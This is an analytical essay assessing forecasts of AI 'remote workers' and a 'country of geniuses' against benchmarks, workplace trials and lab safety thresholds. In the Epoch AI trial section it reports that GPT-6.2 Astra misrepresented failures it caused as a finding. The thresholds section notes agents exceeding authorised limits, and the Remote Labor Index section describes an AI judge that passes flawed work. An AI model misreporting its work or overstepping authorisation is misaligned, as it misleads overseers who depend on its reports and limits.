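The figure of 100 tokens a minute is Aschenbrenner's earlier guess about inner monologue. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, put human thinking at about 380 words, or 500 tokens, a minute. They also try a different method that counts the tokens a model needs to do an hour of human work. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a job that takes a person an hour, or about 1,700 to 17,000 tokens per minute of human work.

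AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed, which makes the human rate 600 words a minute, or about 800 tokens. The blog post 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a digital employee 57.6 million tokens for a month of 160 hours, or 6,000 a minute. If everything else in Aschenbrenner's formula stays the same, these rates give the following populations, before he sets aside half of the GPUs:

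| Basis for r | Tokens a minute | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's inner monologue | 100 | 165 million |
| Denain and colleagues' thinking speed | 500 | 33 million |
| AI 2027's thinking speed | About 800 | About 21 million |
| GPT-5 on an hour-long task, low figure | About 1,700 | 10 million |
| 01.me's digital employee | 6,000 | 2.8 million |
| GPT-5 on an hour-long task, high figure | About 17,000 | 1 million |

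The first three rates are guesses about how fast people think, while the GPT-5 rates come from counting what a model writes before it finishes a job. An employer would care more about the finished job. But the counting method works only for jobs the model can finish, and it doesn't cover the rest of the payroll clerk's work for the month.

OpenAI's output in 2025 shows how much the count depends on the choice. Epoch AI, which published the work by Denain and colleagues, estimates that GPT-5 could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. This figure can be derived from OpenAI's hardware or from ChatGPT's traffic of about 4 billion messages a day. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 790 billion an hour, or four-fifths of what Aschenbrenner's 30 million GPUs would produce in 2027. At 100 tokens a minute per person, OpenAI would already have had about 130 million human-equivalents thinking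 day and night in October 2025.

It did not have 130 million researchers. Many of those tokens were replies to people using a chatbot, and GPT-5 could not do a researcher's whole job. A company can produce the projected number of words without having the projected workforce. The formula gives the size of the population assuming the model is good enough, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

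### How many workers OpenAI could run

Denain and colleagues convert 19 trillion tokens into a number of workers by assuming an eight-hour day. If a person thinks 240,000 tokens in a day, OpenAI could run about 80 million digital workers. If a day's work takes GPT-5 between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, it could run between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods gives a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. However, the summary at the top of their article gives the figure as "tens of millions".

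The article compares its estimate of 7 million workers with the result of an older method, which divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. With 10²⁵ operations a day for OpenAI and 10¹⁵ a second for a brain, the older method gives only about 100,000 workers. The article says this is 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the ratio is about 70.

Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but well under 1 per cent of the world's working population. It is about 700 times the 10,000 or so people who worked at the leading AI labs, and even the low estimate of 400,000 is 40 times that number. Even a very low headcount is therefore enough to support the argument that AI could greatly expand the AI research workforce, as long as the AI workers can do research. A much higher headcount is needed to support the argument that AI labour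 would soon outnumber human labour.

Denain and colleagues stress that their count of workers covers only tasks that AI can already do. They estimate that an hour-long debugging job costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with an engineer. Milkweed's *Compute as People* makes the same restriction and estimates that half an hour on an H100 equals an hour of expert labour. Each H100 would then supply two human-equivalents, and 30 million of them would supply 60 million. Aschenbrenner's inputs give 5.5 human-equivalents per A100, which is a slower chip.

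### Cheaper tokens and more chips

The population is proportional to p, the number of tokens a dollar buys. At $10 per million tokens, the price Denain and colleagues use for GPT-5, Aschenbrenner's 165 million becomes 500 million. At ten times the price Aschenbrenner uses, it would be 16.5 million.

Aschenbrenner expects the price of a token from the best model to stay about the same. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate the best size for a model to the compute used to train it, the cost of running a model grows with the square root of its training compute. Five orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute should therefore make each token 2.5 OOMs more expensive. If 2.5 of the five OOMs come from better algorithms that also make models cheaper to run, the two effects cancel. But his best guess for algorithms is 2 OOMs, which would make tokens about three times as expensive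 (half an OOM) and reduce the population to about 52 million.

He also notes that GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, which supports his assumption better than the square-root argument does. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* later reported a much faster fall in the cost of a given level of performance, about 13-fold a year since 2023. On that trend, a lab with the same hardware could run about 13 times as many workers after a year if it kept to the same level of ability, but it could not count on this if it always used the best model.

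His number of chips looks reasonable. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in 2025 and used 44 per cent of them to run models. A later Epoch AI article describes forecasts that imply roughly fourfold growth in computing capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Two years at that rate would give OpenAI nearly 8 million H100s for running models by late 2027. If an H100 does the work of about three A100s, that is 23 million A100s, close to the 30 million in his calculation.

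Counting chips can also understate growth, because running agents depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Trading copies for speed

A lab can run fewer but faster copies by spreading each one over more chips, which wastes some of the chips' capacity. Aschenbrenner uses an estimate by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that a lab can replace k³ copies with one that runs k² times as fast.

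With k = 5, the lab replaces 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast. If each original copy ran at 5 times human speed, the new one runs at 125 times human speed. The lab's output falls from that of 125 original copies to that of 25, a loss of four-fifths. In general, output falls by a factor of k.

Aschenbrenner applies this trade-off to his 100 million and arrives at about 1 million copies at about 100 times human speed. But the 100 million were human-equivalents, so they already included speed. At 5 times human speed, they amount to 20 million copies, and dividing by 125 leaves 160,000, which would do the work of 20 million people. A million copies at 100 times human speed would do the work of 100 million, so Aschenbrenner's figure leaves out the work lost by trading copies for speed.

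A lab might still accept the loss, because a copy running at 125 times human speed does a year's reasoning in about three days, and 125 slower copies can't match that when each step depends on the one before. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, which Epoch AI summarises, that progress may depend on how well a lab can divide work among millions of virtual researchers and combine the results. Using faster copies avoids some of that difficulty, but they would still have to wait for experiments.

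Aschenbrenner also predicts 100 million researchers working at 100 times human speed soon after AI research is automated. He no longer reduces the number of copies to gain speed, because he expects the AI researchers to find more efficient methods. As a precedent, he cites Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was about ten times as fast as the original GPT-4 and reasoned about as well. His prediction amounts to 10 billion human-equivalents, a hundred times the number in the footnote, and most of it depends on discoveries that nobody has made.

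These speeds also depend on r. GPT-4 ran at 5 times human speed if people think at 100 tokens a minute, but only matched human speed if they think at 500. Amodei instead bases his figure of 10 to 100 times on how fast people read and write. He estimates that a model writes a page in perhaps 20 seconds. If a page holds 500 words, that is 1,500 words a minute, which is far faster than anyone writes but only about four times as fast as Denain and colleagues assume people think.

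### From "millions of instances" to "50 million people"

In October 2024 Amodei wrote of "millions of instances" and, a line later, of "these million copies". He repeats that definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, then asks readers to imagine a country of, "say, 50 million people" appearing in about 2027 and to consider how a national security adviser should assess it. He doesn't explain the number, and "say" suggests he chose it for illustration. He also makes the inhabitants more capable than before, describing each as much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist.

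Amodei is less consistent about their speed. The definition still gives 10 to 100 times human speed. Where he gives the 50 million figure, he writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, and then that the country can take ten cognitive actions for each of ours. Fifty million copies would do the work of 500 million people at ten times human speed, and of 5 billion at a hundred times. If the 50 million are already human-equivalents, 5 million copies at ten times human speed would be enough, which fits "millions of instances". Multiplying the 50 million by ten would then count the speed advantage twice.

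Other forecasts suggest that AIs could do as much work as 50 million people. AI 2027 forecasts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6 per cent of its computing power. That also amounts to 50 million human-equivalents, and it assumes large gains in efficiency before then.

In October 2026, Epoch AI directly estimated how many agents could run at once. All the memory that manufacturers worldwide ship through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If their share of the memory were the same, the three could run 7 to 51 million frontier agents, so a single company's country would probably be smaller than Amodei's. The much larger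 number for open models shows that the population also depends on how capable each agent has to be. Nobody yet knows how much memory or how many tokens a genius would need.

### "Yes-men on servers"

In March 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, doubted that the country's inhabitants would be geniuses. In *The Einstein AI model*, he predicted that current methods would produce "a country of yes-men on servers". Wolf had been a straight-A student who could guess what examiners would ask, and was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thinks AI companies wrongly treat Einstein as a scaled-up good student. They test models on hard questions with known answers, but a breakthrough often begins when someone asks whether everyone else is wrong.

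Wolf and Amodei agree on a good deal, although VentureBeat presented Wolf's post as a direct challenge to Amodei. Both think that one or two discoveries a year account for most scientific progress, and both use CRISPR as an example. Amodei takes the 25-year delay before CRISPR was used for gene editing as evidence that cleverer scientists could have found the technique sooner. Wolf thinks knowing the facts was not enough, because somebody had to see that a bacterial defence could serve a different purpose. They disagree about whether training that makes models better at answering questions will also make them better at finding such uses.

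Amodei's definition already includes creativity, so a model that lacked it would not count as powerful AI. Wolf's objection therefore concerns whether such a system is coming and does not address what a real country of geniuses could do. He also groups together two faults that can occur separately, being too eager to agree with the user and having no original ideas. Training a model to argue back would fix only the first.

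Part of Wolf's argument now looks dated. He said that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts, and compared them to obedient students. By 2026 Amodei was reporting that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. No textbook held those answers, so the models were doing more than a good student does in an exam. This progress is also relevant to Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which includes proving unsolved theorems as an example of what such AI can do.

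Wolf had anticipated this in a postscript, where he expected AI to soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians but said it would not count as the kind of breakthrough he meant. The equivalent in mathematics would be to connect unrelated fields and open a new area of research. He made the same distinction in June 2025, saying that inventing a game like Go is a bigger challenge than mastering it (Fortune, 2025). His standard is high but fair, since Amodei's essay also relies on rare discoveries that change a field. A model that solves open problems still answers questions that people have posed, so more proofs would not settle the disagreement.

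Evidence from research work in autumn 2026 supports part of his distinction. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that OpenAI's agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations and fixed problems, while high-level planning remained a small part of their work. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* describes a trial on tasks from Epoch's own work, in which frontier models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts. These results are closer to a test of the remote worker than of an Einstein, because choosing what to do next is different from overturning a theory, which most human researchers never do. They still suggest that AI systems have so far been better at answering questions than at deciding which ones to ask.

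If that gap persists, the tenfold acceleration of biology becomes doubtful, but much of the case for a very large workforce remains. Millions of tireless specialists who answered whatever their users asked could still write software, analyse data and search for a proof or a security flaw. They would also help users with bad intentions. Amodei's 2026 essay allows for inhabitants who are "completely pliant and obedient", so a lack of originality would not remove every danger he has in mind.

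Wolf suggested testing for originality by giving a model what was known before a recent discovery and seeing whether it begins to produce the right questions. He acknowledged that this is difficult because developers train models on nearly everything people have written, and the test needs a discovery that is not in the model's training data.

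## How the arrival of such workers is tested

Employers already know what they pay remote staff to produce, so researchers can give an AI the same work and compare the results. That makes the remote worker easier to test for than Wolf's original thinker, but scores vary widely between tests. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, matched or beat professionals in about 71 per cent of comparisons on one test and completed 2.5 per cent of the projects on another. The tests cover different amounts of the job, and both leave out some of what Aschenbrenner described.

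### The predicted dates

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027, so in December 2026 it has about a year left. For it to come true, an AI would have to do everything in his description of the new hire, to a standard the employer would accept from a person. He didn't specify how many occupations this must cover or how often the AI may fail, so if an AI partly succeeded, both he and his critics could claim to have been right.

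In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a post on his own blog, Dubach (2026) judged that by May 2026 most of Aschenbrenner's other forecasts, those about technology and infrastructure, had come true or were on course. Aschenbrenner expected models to master GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a generation or two. Claude 3 Opus scored 60 per cent when he wrote, and Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 94.3 per cent. He also anticipated models that reason at length before they answer, a few months before OpenAI released one. These successes are a reason to take his method seriously, but they concern exam scores, hardware and training methods, whereas the remote worker is a forecast about jobs.

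Amodei's forecast is harder to test. In 2024 he gave 2026 as the earliest year for powerful AI, so he would not be wrong if 2026 ended without it. Anthropic was more specific in its March 2025 submission to the White House, giving late 2026 or early 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei sees "a decent chance" that powerful AI arrives within one to two years and a very strong chance that it arrives in the next few.

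No existing test covers all six of his properties. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, comes closer than most on skill. It covers chip design, biology, quantitative trading and eight other specialised fields. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported in November that the best model scored 12 per cent. They left out government, property and insurance because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from fields where the most capable models earn the highest returns. A low score on such a test is some evidence that a country of geniuses has not arrived, but it has little bearing on whether AI can do an ordinary office job.

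### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the test closest to Aschenbrenner's image. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built it by buying finished work from freelancers, most of whom they found on the hiring platform Upwork. Each of the 240 projects consists of a client's brief, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished product. In one, the freelancer turned a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements into a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

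The AI receives the brief and the files, works alone and hands in a result. Three people then compare it with the professional's work and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. Its successful projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, a smaller share because they were cheaper than average.

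Many of the failures were basic. About 18 per cent of the submissions had corrupted files and 36 per cent were incomplete, including a video that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. In others, a house looked different from one picture to the next. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of these failures to agents that couldn't check their own work, particularly when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game. The agents did better at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

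By July 2026 the best score was about six times as high:

| Agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Part of the increase came from giving the models more resources. The original limit was $30 of computing per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. For the last three models in the table, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a limit of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. Each of these models also had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The results therefore overstate how much the models themselves improved. This matters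 less to an employer, who can buy the second AI too. But $150 is three-quarters of the median freelancer's fee, so even successful work may not save much.

The projects omit much of what a remote employee does. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that required talking to the client or being part of a team, and they made sure that every brief contained enough information to finish the job. An AI could therefore pass every project and still be unable to phone a manager about a missing form. The index also contains a lot of design, animation and 3D modelling, which most office workers never do. One project is to redesign an engagement ring, and the payroll clerk would fail badly at it. The top score of 15.8 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of the share of remote jobs that AI can do, and the true share could be higher or lower.

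The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge. The researchers adjusted it using older models, and on those it agreed closely with people. But it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3 per cent. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at using 3D software. Companies that plan to have one AI supervise another could run into the same problem, since both AIs may be weak at the same things.

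Keeping the projects private makes cheating harder but also limits outside checks. Epoch AI, which reviews other groups' benchmarks, rates the index "Not enough info" in its review, *Remote Labor Index*. The scores are also somewhat old, because Anthropic has released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 since Fable 5.

### Single tasks from 44 occupations

AI does far better when each test is a single task. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI benchmark of tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote based on their own work. The tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. In one task, the model acts as a police firearms trainer and writes a report for the chief on buying new rifles. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

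In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals, and the share of comparisons won by OpenAI's models had risen from roughly 10 per cent to 35 per cent in a year, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. In December OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9 per cent of comparisons, but the same model completed 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects.

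The type of work explains some of that gap, because GDPval contains more documents and spreadsheets and much less 3D modelling. The two tests also differ in what the AI has to do. In GDPval the model starts only after a professional has decided that a report is needed, gathered the reference files and specified the format. Transformer notes that models did worse in occupations that depend on relationships built over time, on working out what a client really wants or on judgement that goes beyond the data.

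Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reach a similar conclusion about GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark called APEX-Agents. They expect AI systems that score higher to be more useful, but they consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could automate a whole profession. GDPval's strong results therefore support the claim that AI can save professionals a great deal of time, but they are much weaker evidence that a company could do without those professionals.

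OpenAI now uses a successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The test is internal, and OpenAI produced the result itself. Without the actual score, the gain doesn't show how close the model is to a professional.

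### How long a task AI can finish

Aschenbrenner's worker finishes projects that last weeks, so the length of the task matters as well as its difficulty. METR, the evaluation group whose agent tests he cited in 2024, measures how long a task a model can complete, which it calls the model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model might need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

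In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. For the best models, this task length, called the 50 per cent time horizon, had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Most employers would expect a higher success rate, and at 80 per cent reliability Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was only about 15 minutes.

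A simple formula that fits both numbers shows how much reliability costs:

P = H ÷ (H + t)

P is the chance of success, H is the 50 per cent horizon and t is the time the task takes a person. With H at 60 minutes, P is 0.5 for a 60-minute task and 0.8 for a 15-minute task. If H were 16 hours, the model would have an 80 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task, but only 29 per cent for a 40-hour week's work and 12 per cent for three weeks' work. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks shorter than ten minutes. These figures extend the curve well beyond METR's data, so they are only illustrations. They may also be too high, because when METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon only 27 minutes, a much wider gap than the formula predicts.

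METR's measurements have since reached the limit of its task set. In May 2026 it estimated that the task length at which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview fails half the time was 16 hours or more, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. To measure this length, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, but it has few that are long enough for the best models to fail. Adding more is slow and expensive because a person has to complete each new task first. So 16 hours, or two working days, is a lower limit on what the best models can do, and it doesn't show that they can work for weeks.

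Time horizons may also be a poor guide to work outside programming. When the Center for AI Safety sorted the freelance projects by how long they had taken a professional, the models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or programming jobs that take a professional hours, yet they fail to transcribe music or test a video game, which a professional can do quickly. METR's trend supports a forecast that AI will soon complete much longer software projects. Extending the trend to all remote work also assumes that long tasks are hard for AI because they are long, and the freelance results are evidence against that.

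### Tests in an actual workplace

Epoch AI has tested this more directly by giving AI the work of Epoch's own employees. In February 2026 the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job, but AI failed every task he tried. He expected this to change by the end of the decade. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), he criticised the habit of predicting automation from benchmarks, with GDPval as his main example.

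Epoch AI repeated the exercise in October on a larger scale, with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch AI sets for its human staff. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a supervisor would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work. The models often met the easier requirements and missed the ones that made the work usable.

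In an attempted pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was studying, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager would probably catch this mistake, but only by checking the work closely enough to see what caused the failures.

Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI drops tasks once AI has mastered them, the average score for the remaining tasks will understate how much of the whole job AI can do.

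The overall result is the same for newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, and none met the employee standard. Epoch AI is a small research organisation with demanding standards for writing and design, so an insurer or a call centre might get different results. Even so, its test covers much more of an ordinary working day than GDPval does and doesn't rely on a developer's account of its own product.

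Surveys suggest that businesses are handing work to AI one task at a time. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports that a fifth of workers said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, which 7.1 per cent mentioned, followed by reading work documents and keeping records. These findings do not show that any company has replaced a whole employee.

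Replacement should show up first in freelancing, since a client can just not hire the next person. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting as more people use AI, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Both companies benefit if AI and freelancers appear to complement each other, but the finding is plausible for the current stage, in which AI does some tasks well and people do the rest. In Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom", which he expected only once the worker was complete, clients would instead give whole projects to AI and stop posting them.

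### AI research inside the laboratories

AI companies have gone furthest in using AI for their own research, and they are also the only source for most of the figures. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its model research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, and the AI judge's failure on the freelance projects is a reason to be cautious about such ratings. The share probably did rise, since errors in the ratings would have to change a great deal in six months to produce the whole increase, but its exact size is much less certain.

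OpenAI's "automated research intern" takes on tasks that would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed a person to step in. The tasks OpenAI counts as successes were therefore often completed by an agent and a person working together. Aschenbrenner's worker is supposed to finish much longer projects on its own.

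A list of tasks would make such claims easier to compare across companies. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides an AI company's research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 according to how far current AI automates it. O*NET is a US government database that describes occupations by their tasks. The ratings are Epoch AI's opinions, not measurements, but a company that published its own figures in this form would at least show which tasks its researchers still do. A single percentage doesn't show whether the remaining work is routine checking or deciding what to study.

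### Job descriptions as safety thresholds

AI developers have also used the comparison with an employee to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the month of Amodei's essay, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. One of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only" researcher at Anthropic, or to accelerate AI development dramatically. A model that reached this threshold would require tighter security, possibly at the company's AI Safety Level 4 or above, and additional assurances that it was safe. Anthropic reasoned that such a model could speed up AI development in unpredictable ways.

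In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher now needed only ASL-3 security, which protects the model's weights from most attackers without government backing. Anthropic would also have to write a case identifying the main risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. It reserved ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop theft by states, for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Two months later Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because of concerns about weapons, so the written case became the main new requirement for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher.

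Anthropic had to judge for itself whether a model had reached the threshold. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it relied partly on a staff survey in which no one thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Later that month it replaced the whole policy. Semafor reported that the new version dropped the promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Reaching a threshold therefore no longer committed the company to stop until the safeguards were ready.

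Under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI published in April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. The higher "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. The "High" level describes a more senior employee than Anthropic's 2024 test did, and it depends on how much AI helps researchers, whereas Anthropic's test was whether AI could replace one.

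The difference matters because AI can greatly increase a worker's output before it fully automates her job. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of a researcher's work in almost no time and she does the other 10 per cent at her usual pace. She can then complete ten times as much, although the AI hasn't replaced her. This wouldn't meet a threshold that requires full automation, and would probably meet OpenAI's. However, OpenAI has to estimate what its researchers would have achieved with the tools of 2024, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic's threshold is easier to picture, but its warning could come late.

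Both companies judge danger by whether an AI can do a particular job. This is reasonable for the spread of research ability, because stealing software that can do a research team's work is rather like stealing the team. But being able to do a job doesn't settle how an AI will behave, any more than it did for the payroll clerk. The developer has to establish that separately, particularly since agents have already gone beyond what their developers authorised. Anthropic recognised this problem when it required a written case about misaligned goals for a model that could do the job, since that ability couldn't serve as evidence in the case.

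### How much of the remote worker exists

The most impressive evidence on long projects comes from Anthropic, where an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, each a separate AI process working on part of the problem, for eight days without a break. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that the result starts up on a laptop, with windows, a login screen and network connections. A human team would need far more than a few weeks to build this. But it is a single example that the company selected, in a field where programmers have published a huge amount of code and the AI can test each part as it goes.

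Tests by outsiders also show how much a general instruction can now achieve. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, describes asking the model to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It then read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. This task requires much more of the initiative expected of an employee than anything in GDPval, although launching a business falls short of making $20,000 in sales. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI for intellectual tasks on a computer, but he excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

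At the end of 2026, AI agents have many of the abilities of the worker Aschenbrenner described. They can operate ordinary software, continue for days and complete large projects, especially in programming, when the goal is clear and they can check the result. They are much less dependable when the brief is incomplete or the quality of the work is a matter of judgement. These tests also have not shown an agent getting better at a particular job over months, which Patel considers essential. The Remote Labor Index, GDPval and METR's tasks barely test working with colleagues, which is central to the comparison with a new hire.

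The more favourable figures tend to come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic reported its own research index and the operating-system project, and OpenAI reported the research intern and the GDPval scores for its recent models. The Remote Labor Index, METR's horizons and Epoch AI's workplace tests come from outside these companies and also show rapid progress, but from a lower level. Some of the difference is due to the choice of tasks, so it doesn't prove that the companies exaggerate.

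Reliability without supervision is the missing part that matters most to an employer. One benchmark has models find and calculate figures from real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, IBTimes UK reports. It got each of the rest wrong at least once. An employer who asked each question once would not know which answers to trust, and would have to pay somebody to check them all.

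## From AI workers to a national-security threat

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect AI to upset the balance of power between states, and both argue from a fully developed form of it. Aschenbrenner assumes a remote worker whose output nobody has to check. He starts with one occupation, AI research, and argues that automating it would lead to superintelligence, a race with China and a government project. Amodei assumes a country in which everyone is a genius and asks who will own it.

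### From remote workers to a government project

Aschenbrenner spreads his argument over several chapters. It has seven steps:

1. By about 2027, AI systems can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.
2. Companies set hundreds of millions of these systems to work on AI research.
3. The automated researchers make a decade of algorithmic progress in about a year.
4. That progress takes AI quickly from human level to superintelligence.
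5. Superintelligence gives the state that has it a decisive economic and military advantage.
6. China competes for it, partly by stealing the secrets of American labs.
7. The US government steps in, and by 2027 or 2028 there is some form of government AGI project.

The remote worker illustrates step 1, and a large number of them illustrates step 2. The later steps need other support. Algorithms have been improving by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, so a decade of progress is about 5 OOMs. To fit that into one year, research would have to go ten times as fast. A huge workforce doesn't guarantee that speed, because the researchers also have to divide up the work and wait for experiments. If research went only three times as fast, the same progress would take more than three years. That would still be extraordinary, but rivals would have much longer to catch up, steal the methods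 or negotiate.

Aschenbrenner's argument has a different gap at the step to superintelligence. Nobody knows how many orders of magnitude of effective compute separate a competent AI researcher from a superintelligence, so he is extending the trend to a level of ability where there are no measurements.

He illustrates the military advantage with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years crushed a large Iraqi army. If AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, a small lead in AI could have the same effect. But the coalition had already built its aircraft and missiles. Even if an AI designed a better drone, an army would still need factories, materials, tests and trained crews before it could use one. Cyberattacks need much less of this, so an advantage would probably appear there first.

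To be decisive, the advantage would also have to overcome nuclear weapons, since a country losing a conventional war can still use them to threaten its enemy's cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this, for instance by finding submarines that nobody can track today. That may be right, but it depends on how well sensors can detect submarines in the ocean, and the description of a remote worker isn't evidence for or against that.

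The last two steps, which are about governments, could happen even if the argument's middle steps are wrong. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage would have reason to race, guard its labs and perhaps take them over, whether or not the advantage was real. A government AGI project would therefore be poor evidence that superintelligence was near. Aschenbrenner seems to want such a project as well as predict it, since he writes that "no startup can handle superintelligence".

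If each of the seven steps is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the whole sequence has only about a one-in-five chance of happening. For an outcome this serious, that would be more than enough to warrant a government's attention. But it is much less confident than Aschenbrenner is in his introduction, where he writes that "before long, The Project will be on".

He doesn't assume that winning the race would be safe. He writes that things could easily go wrong during a rapid increase in AI's abilities, and asks whether the free world will manage to avoid destroying itself. He argues that a comfortable lead over China would give the United States time to slow down and work on safety.

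### A coalition of democracies

Amodei reaches a similar policy by a shorter route. His argument, which he began in October 2024 and extended in January 2025, has five steps:

1. Powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and building it will take millions of chips.
2. It will not favour democracy by its nature, and it could greatly improve propaganda and surveillance.
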